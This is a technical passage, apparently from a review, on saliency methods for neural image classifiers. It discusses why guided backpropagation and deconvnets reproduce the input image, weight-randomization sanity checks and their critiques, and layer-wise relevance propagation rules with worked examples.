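Patches in real photographs differ in length. The patches (0.1, 0.2) and (1, 2) contain the same pattern at different strengths, and dividing each by its length gives (0.45, 0.89). A faint texture would therefore be recovered as strongly as a bold one. The derivation supports recovery of the pattern within each patch, but not of the differences in strength between patches. The result should look more like a photograph with its local contrast evened out.

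Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt, who also studies these methods, for pointing out an error in the proof of this theorem. The direction of the average follows from symmetry alone, and the final rescaling of the map removes any error in the average's length.

The weights also don't have to be Gaussian. Zheng and colleagues prove a similar result for any isotropic weights, meaning that filters are equally likely to point in any direction. They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. Isotropic weights drawn from a ring reproduced the image about as well as Gaussian weights, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse and distorted the colours. A large filter with independent uniform entries should behave almost like an isotropic one for most patches, so the gap is surprisingly large and may have another cause.

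### Local filters, pooling and depth

The averaging works only if there are enough filters for the size of each patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that for patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, at most about a thousand filters with different random weights are needed to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network would need far more hidden units, because each one receives the entire image, which is 150,528 numbers for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

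In experiments, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, a fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The ratio of units to inputs cannot explain that last result by itself. The fully connected network has 70,000 units for 12,288 input values, while the convolutional network has 64 filters for patches of 147 values. The convolutional network also benefits from overlapping patches. Its filters are seven pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so about 12 patches cover each pixel and their errors partly cancel.

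The theory predicts that the deconvnet will produce noise in this simple network, yet its pictures of real classifiers have clear structure. Max pooling accounts for the difference. A random unit is inactive half the time, so if the four units in a 2 × 2 window were independent, all four would be inactive in only one window in 16. The switch sends the signal to the unit with the largest value, which is therefore nearly always active. This keeps most of the signal away from inactive units, as the ReLU mask would.

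When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, the deconvnet produced a recognizable picture instead of noise, while the other two methods behaved as before. This also explains why the deconvnet failed when Springenberg and colleagues used it without switches. Switches are an imperfect substitute because they select a unit even in a window where every unit is inactive, and they drop every active unit except the largest. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

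For deeper networks, they argue that the signal reaching the first hidden layer still behaves like independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0, so the same calculation applies. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem. If guided backpropagation pulls the signal at each layer towards that layer's input, the signal reaching the first hidden layer should resemble that layer's activations, which are never negative.

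Zheng and colleagues call this dependence a gap and prove a different result to fill it. They compare a backward signal that points in the same direction as a layer's activations with one whose entries are independent random numbers. If the filters have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, the aligned signal gives a map at least as close to the layer's input as the random signal does. Large random filters nearly meet these conditions, but trained filters meet them less well.

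They then replaced the true gradient rule in VGG-16 with the guided rule, one layer at a time from the top. The more layers they replaced, the more closely the map matched the photograph, and the match was better with random weights than with trained ones. So the argument for deep networks had to be revised, but the revised version also implies that guided backpropagation reconstructs the input.

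### Tests on VGG-16

Nie and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on VGG-16, with random weights and with weights trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When the weights were random, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced fine details of a photograph of a tabby cat, while the gradient produced noise. The trained network's pictures contained less of the photograph. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the detail comes from what the network has learned.

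ResNet-50, a network with skip connections, gave broadly similar results, but with grid-like textures that Nie and colleagues tentatively blame on those connections.

To measure class sensitivity, they took 10,000 ImageNet images, chose two class logits at random for each, and computed the distance between the two logits' maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, in both the random and the trained network. In the trained network, the deconvnet's average was slightly larger than guided backpropagation's.

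A small distance is strong evidence that a method ignores the choice of class. A large distance is harder to interpret, because the gradient also had a large distance in the random network, where its maps look like noise and the classes are meaningless. Those maps are accurate, since each random logit is a different function of the pixels, but a person could learn nothing about cats or dogs from them.

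*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) applied the same measure to more methods and found another cause of large distances. One method returned an all-zero map whenever the logit was negative, so its two maps were far apart if one logit was positive and the other negative. For other images, its two maps were almost the same.

Nie and colleagues also tested an adversarial image, which is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. They altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

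The two unchanged maps clearly failed to reflect the change in the decision. The test is less convincing as evidence in the gradient's favor. Smilkov and colleagues saw derivatives vary widely, so the gradient map might have changed about as much after a harmless change of the same size.

In the most informative test, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more of the convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the photograph. Then loading trained weights into the fully connected layers made almost no difference. VGG-16 combines its features into class scores in the fully connected layers, so a map that barely changes when those layers are trained cannot explain how the network chose a class.

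They also randomized one layer at a time in an otherwise fully trained network. A random first layer made the picture blurry. The picture stayed clean with a random middle layer, though much of the background was still visible, and with a random layer near the end of the convolutional part, which removed the background. The early convolutional layers therefore affected the picture more than the later ones.

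### What training leaves in the picture

After training, a network's filters no longer point in every direction equally often. The first layer of an image classifier mostly detects edges, so a patch of plain sky may activate few or none of its filters, and the ReLU masks then remove that patch from the visualization. Later layers remove patches that lack other patterns. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery and describe it as a filtered copy of the photograph that omits some background a simple edge detector would keep.

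One explanation for the lack of class sensitivity in trained networks is that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for every unit in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Because of rectification, a class map is a weighted average of these pictures with only positive weights, so it looks nearly the same for every class.

Their evidence for the first step is that the weights into two randomly chosen units have very similar histograms. This is weak support, because a histogram does not record which weight belongs to which input. For example, the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram but respond to opposite patterns. The experiments with partly trained networks support the conclusion more directly.

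Zheng and colleagues looked at which layers of a trained VGG-16 lose parts of the photograph. They sent the activations at an intermediate layer, rather than a signal from the output, back to the pixels. The resulting pictures kept the branches behind a bird but had already lost colour. The researchers concluded that the lower layers discard colour and the higher layers discard background.

The two groups disagree about what partial recovery means for explanation. Nie and colleagues say the pictures are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, while Zheng and colleagues say the pictures represent the input information that the network uses to decide.

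Both positions go too far for trained networks. If a patch activates no filters in the first layer, small changes to it cannot affect any logit, so its absence from the map reflects a real limit on what can influence the decision. But a patch that does activate filters can contribute to any class's logit, so its presence in the map does not mean that it favoured the chosen class. A blank area is also ambiguous, because rectification removes patches whose influence passes through negative signals.

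To support their view, Zheng and colleagues gave the guided map to a classifier as a new image and compared the resulting evidence for the class with that from the original photograph. On CIFAR-10, the images fell into two groups, one where the evidence from the map and the photograph was similar and one where it differed greatly. The classifier was more often right about the first group.

That correlation may help predict errors, but the measure cannot distinguish an explanation from a reconstruction. An exact copy of the photograph would get the highest possible score because it would leave the evidence unchanged.

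### Does the true gradient depend on the class?

Most of this work uses the true gradient as the standard of comparison, but the sources conflict on whether gradient maps are sensitive to the class. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi for the observation that they are very sensitive, although Mahendran and Vedaldi report the opposite. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), which Vedaldi co-wrote, describes the earlier experiment as evidence that gradient, deconvnet and guided maps are all insensitive to the class.

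Some of the conflict comes from how people turn derivatives into a map. In the small cat-and-dog network from the first section, the gradient is (1, 3) for the cat logit and (1, −3) for the dog logit. A saliency map that shows only the size of each derivative is (1, 3) for both, so it doesn't distinguish the two classes.

Rebuffi and colleagues measured class sensitivity in VGG-16 by correlating the maps for the most and least likely classes across 1,000 ImageNet images. The correlation for guided backpropagation was close to 1 at every layer they tested. When they added up signed derivatives across channels, the gradient maps for the two classes were negatively correlated. Other methods that add up signed values, including gradient × input, also had negative correlations.

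They consider a correlation of zero ideal, because the least likely class is not in the image and its map should be uninformative. For signed maps, a negative correlation is also reasonable, since evidence for one class often counts against another. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies these methods to time series, points out that a classifier with two classes should produce nearly opposite maps.

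Signs cannot explain the whole conflict, because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures that kept them. They made the comparison by eye, and two noisy maps concentrated on the same object look alike even if they differ at most pixels. The distance that Nie and colleagues used counts all of those small differences. Both findings could be correct if the masks and switches mainly determine where the gradient is large, while the class determines its sign and exact size at each pixel. The gradient would then contain information about the class, but someone looking at a typical saliency map would see little of it.

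The result also depends on which classes are compared. *CASE* (2025) compares the top 5% of pixels for a network's two most likely classes, which is a harder test than comparing the most and least likely. Grad-CAM, which uses true gradients at a late layer, often failed to separate the two classes, especially on ResNet and VGG networks. Some of that overlap may be correct, since the two classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and the network may use many of the same pixels for both. *Don't Get Me Wrong* adds that similar maps can mean the classifier never learned features that distinguish the classes.

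That excuse is weak for guided backpropagation. It had the worst class sensitivity of the methods in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), which compared maps for the most and least likely classes on two datasets and two networks. Its maps for "cat" and "bed" on one image were almost identical. Methods that alter the input and measure the change in output highlighted complementary regions for the two classes. The networks therefore did respond to different parts of the image for different classes, but guided backpropagation's maps did not show the difference.

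## Randomizing the model's weights as a test

When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16's fully connected layers, guided backpropagation drew almost the same picture as it had with random weights there. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test for explanation methods. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

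1. An explanation of a trained model must depend on what the model learned.
2. Replacing the model's weights with random numbers destroys what it learned.
3. Therefore, a map that stays the same after the replacement does not explain the trained model.

This test does not require knowing the correct map for an image classifier, which is usually unknown. It can only rule methods out, because a method that produced fresh random noise for each set of weights would also pass.

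### Three ways to remove what a network learned

In cascading randomization, an experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, then randomizes each layer below it in turn until the whole network is random, computing a map at every stage. Independent randomization replaces the weights of one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, so any change in the map is due to randomizing that layer.

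In the label randomization test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can only do this by memorizing, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. A map from this network should differ from the map of a network trained on the real labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight tests on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, randomizing it in 17 stages. They ran all three tests on a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothing). They drew most of the random weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, with the extreme values cut off. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

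None of these procedures produces a completely blank network. A convolutional network with random weights still applies the same filter at every position, and some of its filters respond to edges. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), cites an experiment in which features from a random convolutional network were good enough to classify MNIST digits with 2% error. A network that memorizes shuffled labels also has to learn enough detail to tell the training images apart. So randomization destroys the learned decision about the class but leaves some of the response to simple patterns.

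The workshop paper explains why maps might change little when the model's weights are randomized. If the lower layers compute features g(x) and the upper layers compute f(g(x)), a map may depend almost entirely on g(x). Lower layers with random weights still detect edges, so the map would look much the same with or without training.

### Measuring the change in a map

One of the similarity measures is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each pixel's score with its rank in the map and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

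The structural similarity index, or SSIM, is closer to a visual comparison. It compares the two maps in small windows, which were five pixels wide in these experiments. If the windows have means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, then

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1.

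Rank correlation and SSIM can disagree. Doubling the scores (1, 2, 3) to (2, 4, 6) keeps their order, so the rank correlation between the two sets is 1, but their SSIM is only 0.64 if c₁ and c₂ are negligible. Two maps can also have a fairly high SSIM because their light and dark areas are similar, even when the exact rankings of their pixels are unrelated.

Adebayo and colleagues added a third measure, which correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. To see what a low score looks like, they compared random noise with maps from the gradient, integrated gradients and gradient × input. All the scores were within 0.005 of zero.

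### Guided backpropagation and the edge detector

The true gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed with both random weights and shuffled labels. Integrated gradients and gradient × input were harder to classify, because the input's outline remained visible in their maps even when the network was completely random.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the surviving maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, so randomizing a classifier cannot affect it. Its output still looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. That output can also appear to explain a classification, because a viewer who knows that the photograph shows a bird will see the bird's outline and mistake it for the reason for the classification.

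To find out where the edges in saliency maps come from, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across an image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The true gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, all the nearby units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Near an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

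For example, suppose a row of pixels has brightness 1 on the left and 4 on the right, and the filter is (1, −3, 1). In the uniform areas the filter gives −1 and −4, so those units are inactive. The unit centred on the last dark pixel gets 1 − 3 + 4 = 2 and is the only active one. The gradient is therefore (1, −3, 1) around the edge and zero everywhere else. If the sign of every weight is reversed, the gradient is 1 in the uniform areas and (2, −2, 2) around the edge, so the edge stands out with either filter.

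These maps are true gradients, and they describe the network correctly. With the first filter, a small change in brightness far from the edge doesn't change the output. So a map that resembles the output of an edge detector may be accurate if the network detects edges. The resemblance becomes a problem when the network changes and the map does not, so the randomization results are stronger evidence than the visual comparison.

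### A bug in the original code

The first results made guided backpropagation seem less dependent on the weights than it is. Adebayo and colleagues reported in a workshop paper that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM explanations did not change at all, no matter how much of Inception v3 was randomized. This is hard to believe for Guided Grad-CAM, because its Grad-CAM factor should change as soon as the output layer does.

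Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, obtained different guided maps when they repeated the test. They then confirmed a bug in the code for *Sanity Checks*. The bug had kept the maps of both methods identical for early layers. Adebayo and colleagues published a correction alongside their code. They withdrew the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant and acknowledged that random lower layers distort the map. They kept the claim that the map does not depend on the higher layers, and added that a completely random network still gives a map that looks very similar to the input image. The theory of image recovery predicts this similarity.

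The corrected finding agrees with Nie and colleagues' experiments. Sixt and colleagues used a different software package and also found that the guided map from VGG-16 stayed the same when they randomized the last layer.

Sixt and colleagues tested more methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 validation images. Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and RectGrad all failed. So did PatternAttribution, Excitation Backprop, Deep Taylor Decomposition and the common positive-weighted versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which all send shares of the output score backward instead of a gradient. In this group, the SSIM between the original and new maps stayed close to 1 even when some convolutional layers were random.

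Of the methods that Sixt and colleagues classed as modifying the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed the test. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. The simplest relevance propagation rule also passed, but they classed it with the gradient methods because it gives the same result as gradient × input in a ReLU network. They traced most of the failures to rules that send only positive values backward.

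### Signed and absolute maps

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the workshop paper within months. They examined one of its results, the near-perfect rank correlation between integrated gradients maps from trained and randomized MNIST networks, and traced it to two choices in the analysis.

The workshop paper took the absolute value of every score before comparing maps. Suppose four pixels have brightness 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the average gradients at those pixels are (1, −1, 1, −1) in one network and (−1, −1, 1, 1) in another. With a black baseline, the integrated gradients scores are (8, −4, 2, −1) and (−8, −4, 2, 1). The rank correlation of these signed scores is −0.2, but it rises to 1 when absolute values are taken, because the two maps become identical.

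The other choice was to include pixels whose score is always zero. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, regardless of the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. If two maps share that many zeros and their other scores are positive and unrelated, their rank correlation is still about 0.98.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test on 50 digits. The correlation fell to 0 when they kept the signs. When they used absolute values and only the non-black pixels, it dropped sharply when they randomized the output layer and then stayed at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the input. When they multiplied the same digit by two different random vectors, the absolute values of the products had an average correlation of 0.424.

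That figure is a better baseline for this kind of map than the zero that *Sanity Checks* obtained with random noise. Because two unrelated models also give a correlation of 0.4, a correlation of that size is not evidence that a map partly ignores the model.

Sundararajan and Taly coloured positive and negative scores differently in maps of a handwritten 8. As the network became random, parts of the digit changed sign and continuous strokes broke up into scattered pieces. The scores' total also fell towards zero, along with the digit's logit. A viewer would not notice this drop, because software usually stretches each map to the full brightness range before displaying it.

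So integrated gradients does depend on the weights, although this is hard to see in an absolute-value map. In response to the reply, *Sanity Checks* reports rank correlations with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that explanation methods are trustworthy, and they tested only integrated gradients on MNIST.

Their reply hardly applies to guided backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input. Sixt and colleagues also noticed that randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole relevance map without changing its pattern, which can make the map seem to have changed more than it has. They therefore compared each new map with both the original and its negative, and used the higher SSIM.

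Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the input directly by computing integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication. On an Inception network, the maps without the multiplication looked random from the third stage of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half that of the ordinary version. But the rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized. The ordinary version would therefore fail the test if judged only by SSIM but pass if judged only by rank correlation.

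They ran the same comparison on BERT, a language model, after training it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Here both versions changed as soon as the classification layer was randomized, with median similarities near zero. BERT represents each word or word piece as a long list of numbers, and the explanation adds up the scores over that list. Positive and negative scores largely cancel, and unlike pixels, the numbers have no spatial pattern that could show through. These results come from only a few inputs (one in the main comparison and ten in a follow-up), but the same reasoning would apply to most text models.

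### Pictures with two objects

Another objection is that the correct map might not change when the weights do. An MNIST image contains one white digit on a black background. A trained network has to use the digit, and a random network has little else to respond to, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for both.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put this in terms of cause and effect. The researcher wants to know how the choice of model, trained or random, affects the map. But the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher explains. On a task such as MNIST, the two influences line up, so the maps look similar for a reason that has nothing to do with the explanation method. Yona and Greenfeld propose comparing the maps on several tasks t:

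Λ(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) · (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′))

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map for image x from a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The formula is not ideal, because a positive difference on one task could cancel a negative difference on another. In practice, each task was examined separately.

They designed tasks in which they knew where the network would have to look:

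- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognize the altered images. On complete digits, its guided map was clearly different from a random network's map.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy, and the guided maps highlighted the shape in one case and the digit in the other.
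- They put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, with only one of them determining the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the example they show, its guided map highlighted only the espresso, while a random ResNet-18 and one without the fine-tuning gave maps that highlighted both.

The true gradient also passed in these experiments. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the true gradient to guided backpropagation. They still agree that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it.

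The evidence is mainly example images, but a few examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on training. After the correction, however, nobody needed to defend that claim. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, which differ in their lower layers as well as their upper ones. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn lower-layer filters that respond weakly to them, and guided backpropagation would then leave the baboon out of its map even if the map didn't depend on the last layer at all.

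A stricter experiment would train one network to name both the digit and the shape, so that both answers share the same lower layers, and then compare its maps for the two answers. Guided backpropagation failed a similar comparison, between "cat" and "bed", in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*.

Sixt and colleagues also thought the usual datasets had affected the debate, but in the opposite direction, by helping to hide the faults of modified backward passes for years. Most images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain a single class of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

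### One method, different networks

The result also depends on the network's design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that draw boxes around objects. They inspected maps for 15 detections and scored each combination on six visible features, such as whether the randomized network's map had a different texture or looked like an edge detector's output.

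| Network | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

A higher score means the map was more sensitive to the weights. Adding SmoothGrad did not change any score. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the quality of an explanation depends more on the network than on the method.

The top row of the table does not support that conclusion, because its score of 7 is effectively a score for the true gradient. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and behaves like the gradient, as Padmanabhan and colleagues observe.

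After randomization, Faster R-CNN produced maps with a checkerboard pattern. SSIM remained high because the grid was similar, even though the pattern had moved across the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues say in one place that Faster R-CNN failed and in another that every method passed because the maps had changed. Both descriptions are possible because there is no agreed amount of change that counts as passing.

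### What can be concluded from a failure

If a map stays exactly the same whatever weights an experimenter puts in the last layer, it contains no information about those weights, so nobody can use it to find out how they turned features into a class. This holds for that network and that image without any assumption about what the correct map looks like. Yona and Greenfeld's examples don't change this conclusion, because they concern other networks trained on other tasks.

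Real maps usually change a little, and then the argument holds only if the correct explanation has changed substantially and the similarity measure can detect this. Comparing the method's map with the true gradient helps to check the first condition. If the gradient changes at many pixels, the network's response to small changes in the input has changed, and a method that gives the same map does not reflect that change. If the gradient's map also stays about the same, the two networks may be using the same pixels, and the test reveals little about either method.

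A method that fails the randomization test can still describe the lower layers well. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans used to detect Alzheimer's disease, where simple local features predict the disease and the image contains no competing object. A map that ignores the last layers could help find affected tissue in these scans, but it would not help explain a wrong diagnosis.

The comparison table in Sarpong and Commey's survey leaves out these conditions. It marks guided backpropagation as failing the test, which is correct for the upper layers of ReLU image classifiers, but a single entry cannot show that the method does respond to changes in the lower layers.

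### Using maps to find faulty models

Failing the test matters in practice if people use maps to find faults in their models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created four kinds of fault and checked whether explanation methods revealed them. One was the accidental loss of trained weights, which they simulated by cascading randomization in VGG-16. Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one version of relevance propagation all gave maps that were insensitive to the higher layers, so an engineer using them could fail to notice that a model's last layers were random.

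The same methods did better with a misleading background. The researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier on these images. It labeled empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. They compared each method's maps with two reference masks. One gave all the importance to the background, and the other weighted the background by the method's own map of the same scene without an animal.

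| Method | SSIM with the plain background mask | SSIM with the weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Deconvnet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image. It had nearly the worst score with one mask and the best with the other, so the score depends heavily on the mask. Scoring with the weighted mask is also a weak test of whether a map reflects the model. An edge detector would probably score well, since it would find the same bamboo stems with or without a dog in front of them. Random noise scored almost exactly zero, but beating noise is too easy to show that a map reflects the model.

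For the third fault, they flipped 10% of the labels in a training set of birds and dogs. The maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a model trained with the correct labels, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods. Some of this similarity may be correct, because the model matched 93.2% of its training labels. If that figure counts the flipped labels as right answers, the model may have learned only about a third of them and treated the other mislabelled images normally.

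The last fault was giving a model images of a kind it had not been trained on. The researchers gave clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST to a clothing classifier and to three models that had not been trained on clothing, then compared the resulting maps.

| Unsuitable model | True gradient, SSIM | True gradient, rank correlation | Guided backpropagation, SSIM | Guided backpropagation, rank correlation |
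|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Bird and dog classifier | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Guided maps resembled each other more by both measures, as expected if they mostly describe the clothing. The gradient maps also looked fairly similar, even though their pixel rankings were unrelated, so someone judging them by eye could easily miss that the model was the wrong one.

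Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings for three of the models:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
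|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected both the mislabelled model and a model with a random output layer, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They seldom cited the maps as a reason. With the misleading background, most participants noticed that the map did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the model.

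The participants may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are familiar. Someone checking an unfamiliar kind of medical scan could not spot a wrong answer as easily and might rely more on the map. The study did not include guided backpropagation, so it does not show whether a clean map that is unaffected by a random output layer would have led anyone to approve the broken model.

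## Rules that pass a relevance score backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class's logit among the inputs. It passes portions of the logit, called relevance, backward through the network, whereas the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pass back a signal that resembles a derivative. Each input receives a score for or against the class. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for neural networks and for an older type of image classifier that counts recurring visual patterns.

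LRP is a family of rules, and the choice of rule matters because some passed the randomization tests of Sixt and colleagues and others failed.

### One unit under five rules

The backward pass starts at the chosen output, whose relevance equals its logit. Each unit j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs. An input i with activation aᵢ and weight wᵢⱼ contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the unit's value before the ReLU, zⱼ, which is the sum of these contributions. Under the basic rule set out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), input i receives the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of Rⱼ, and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it.

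The other rules use different fractions. Write z⁺ for a contribution with negative values replaced by 0, and z⁻ for a contribution with positive values replaced by 0. The fractions are:

- basic: zᵢⱼ / zⱼ
- ε: zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))
- γ: (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺)
- αβ: α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁻, with α − β = 1
- z-plus: zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁺

The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. The γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions and approaches z-plus as γ grows. The αβ rule divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, it reduces to the z-plus rule.

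Suppose a unit has inputs (2, 1, 3), weights (3, 3, −2) and no bias. The contributions are 6, 3 and −6, so the unit's value is 3. Let its relevance also be 3.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| ε = 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | −4.5 | 2.25 |
| γ = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| z-plus | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

All five rules give x₁ twice the score of x₂, but their scores for x₃ differ. Setting x₃ to 0 would raise the unit's output from 3 to 9, as its basic score of −6 predicts. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 3, which also matches its basic score. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by only 3 instead of 6, because the ReLU's output can't go below zero. The z-plus scores predict none of these changes. They divide the output among the inputs that raised it and assign zero to the input that lowered it.

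The basic rule can produce large scores of opposite sign when contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution were −8.9, the unit's value and relevance would both be 0.1, but the basic rule would still assign scores of 6, 3 and −8.9. The αβ rule with α = 2 would assign 0.13, 0.07 and −0.1. These scores make the map less extreme but no longer show how strongly the inputs oppose each other.

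People often use different rules in different layers. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the ε rule with ε = 1 to the final classification layer and the αβ rule to the convolutional layers. An ε this large can filter out weakly active units as well as prevent division by zero. A unit with a value of 3 loses a quarter of its relevance, while one with a value of 0.1 loses 91%.

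### Conservation

An LRP rule is conservative if total relevance is the same at every layer, so that the input scores add up to the logit. This holds whenever the fractions of its relevance that each unit passes back sum to 1.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show that useless maps can meet this requirement. A map that gives every pixel an equal share of the score is conservative, and so is one that gives the whole score to the first pixel. Neither map uses anything about the network except its output. The paper also requires every score to be zero or positive, which amounts to assuming that the image contains no evidence against the class. Both maps meet this requirement too.

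Conservation does guarantee that the scores are in the same units as the logit and that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Achtibat and colleagues rely on this when they let relevance through only one channel of a hidden layer and add up the relevance that reaches the layers below. They interpret the sum as the contribution of a concept, such as a dotted texture in a photograph of a woodpecker. However, an input's share of the relevance depends on which conservative rule is used. In the table above, x₁ accounts for 200% of the unit's relevance under the basic rule, 100% under the γ rule and 67% under z-plus.

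Some rules conserve relevance only under certain conditions. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the denominators of the αβ rule include the bias and a stabilizer, which absorb some of the relevance. The αβ rule also needs contributions of both signs to conserve relevance. If a unit has only positive contributions, no input receives the negative share, and with α = 2 the unit passes down twice its relevance unless the software has an exception for this case. Hidden unit A in the cat-and-dog network has only positive contributions, and applying the αβ formula literally there, with α = 2 and β = 1, gives the two inputs scores that total 15, although the cat logit is 5.

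Conservation also explains why whole maps sometimes changed sign in the randomization tests. The z-plus rule starts with the logit and only divides it up, so if randomizing the last layer makes the logit negative, the map has no positive scores.

### When the basic rule equals gradient × input

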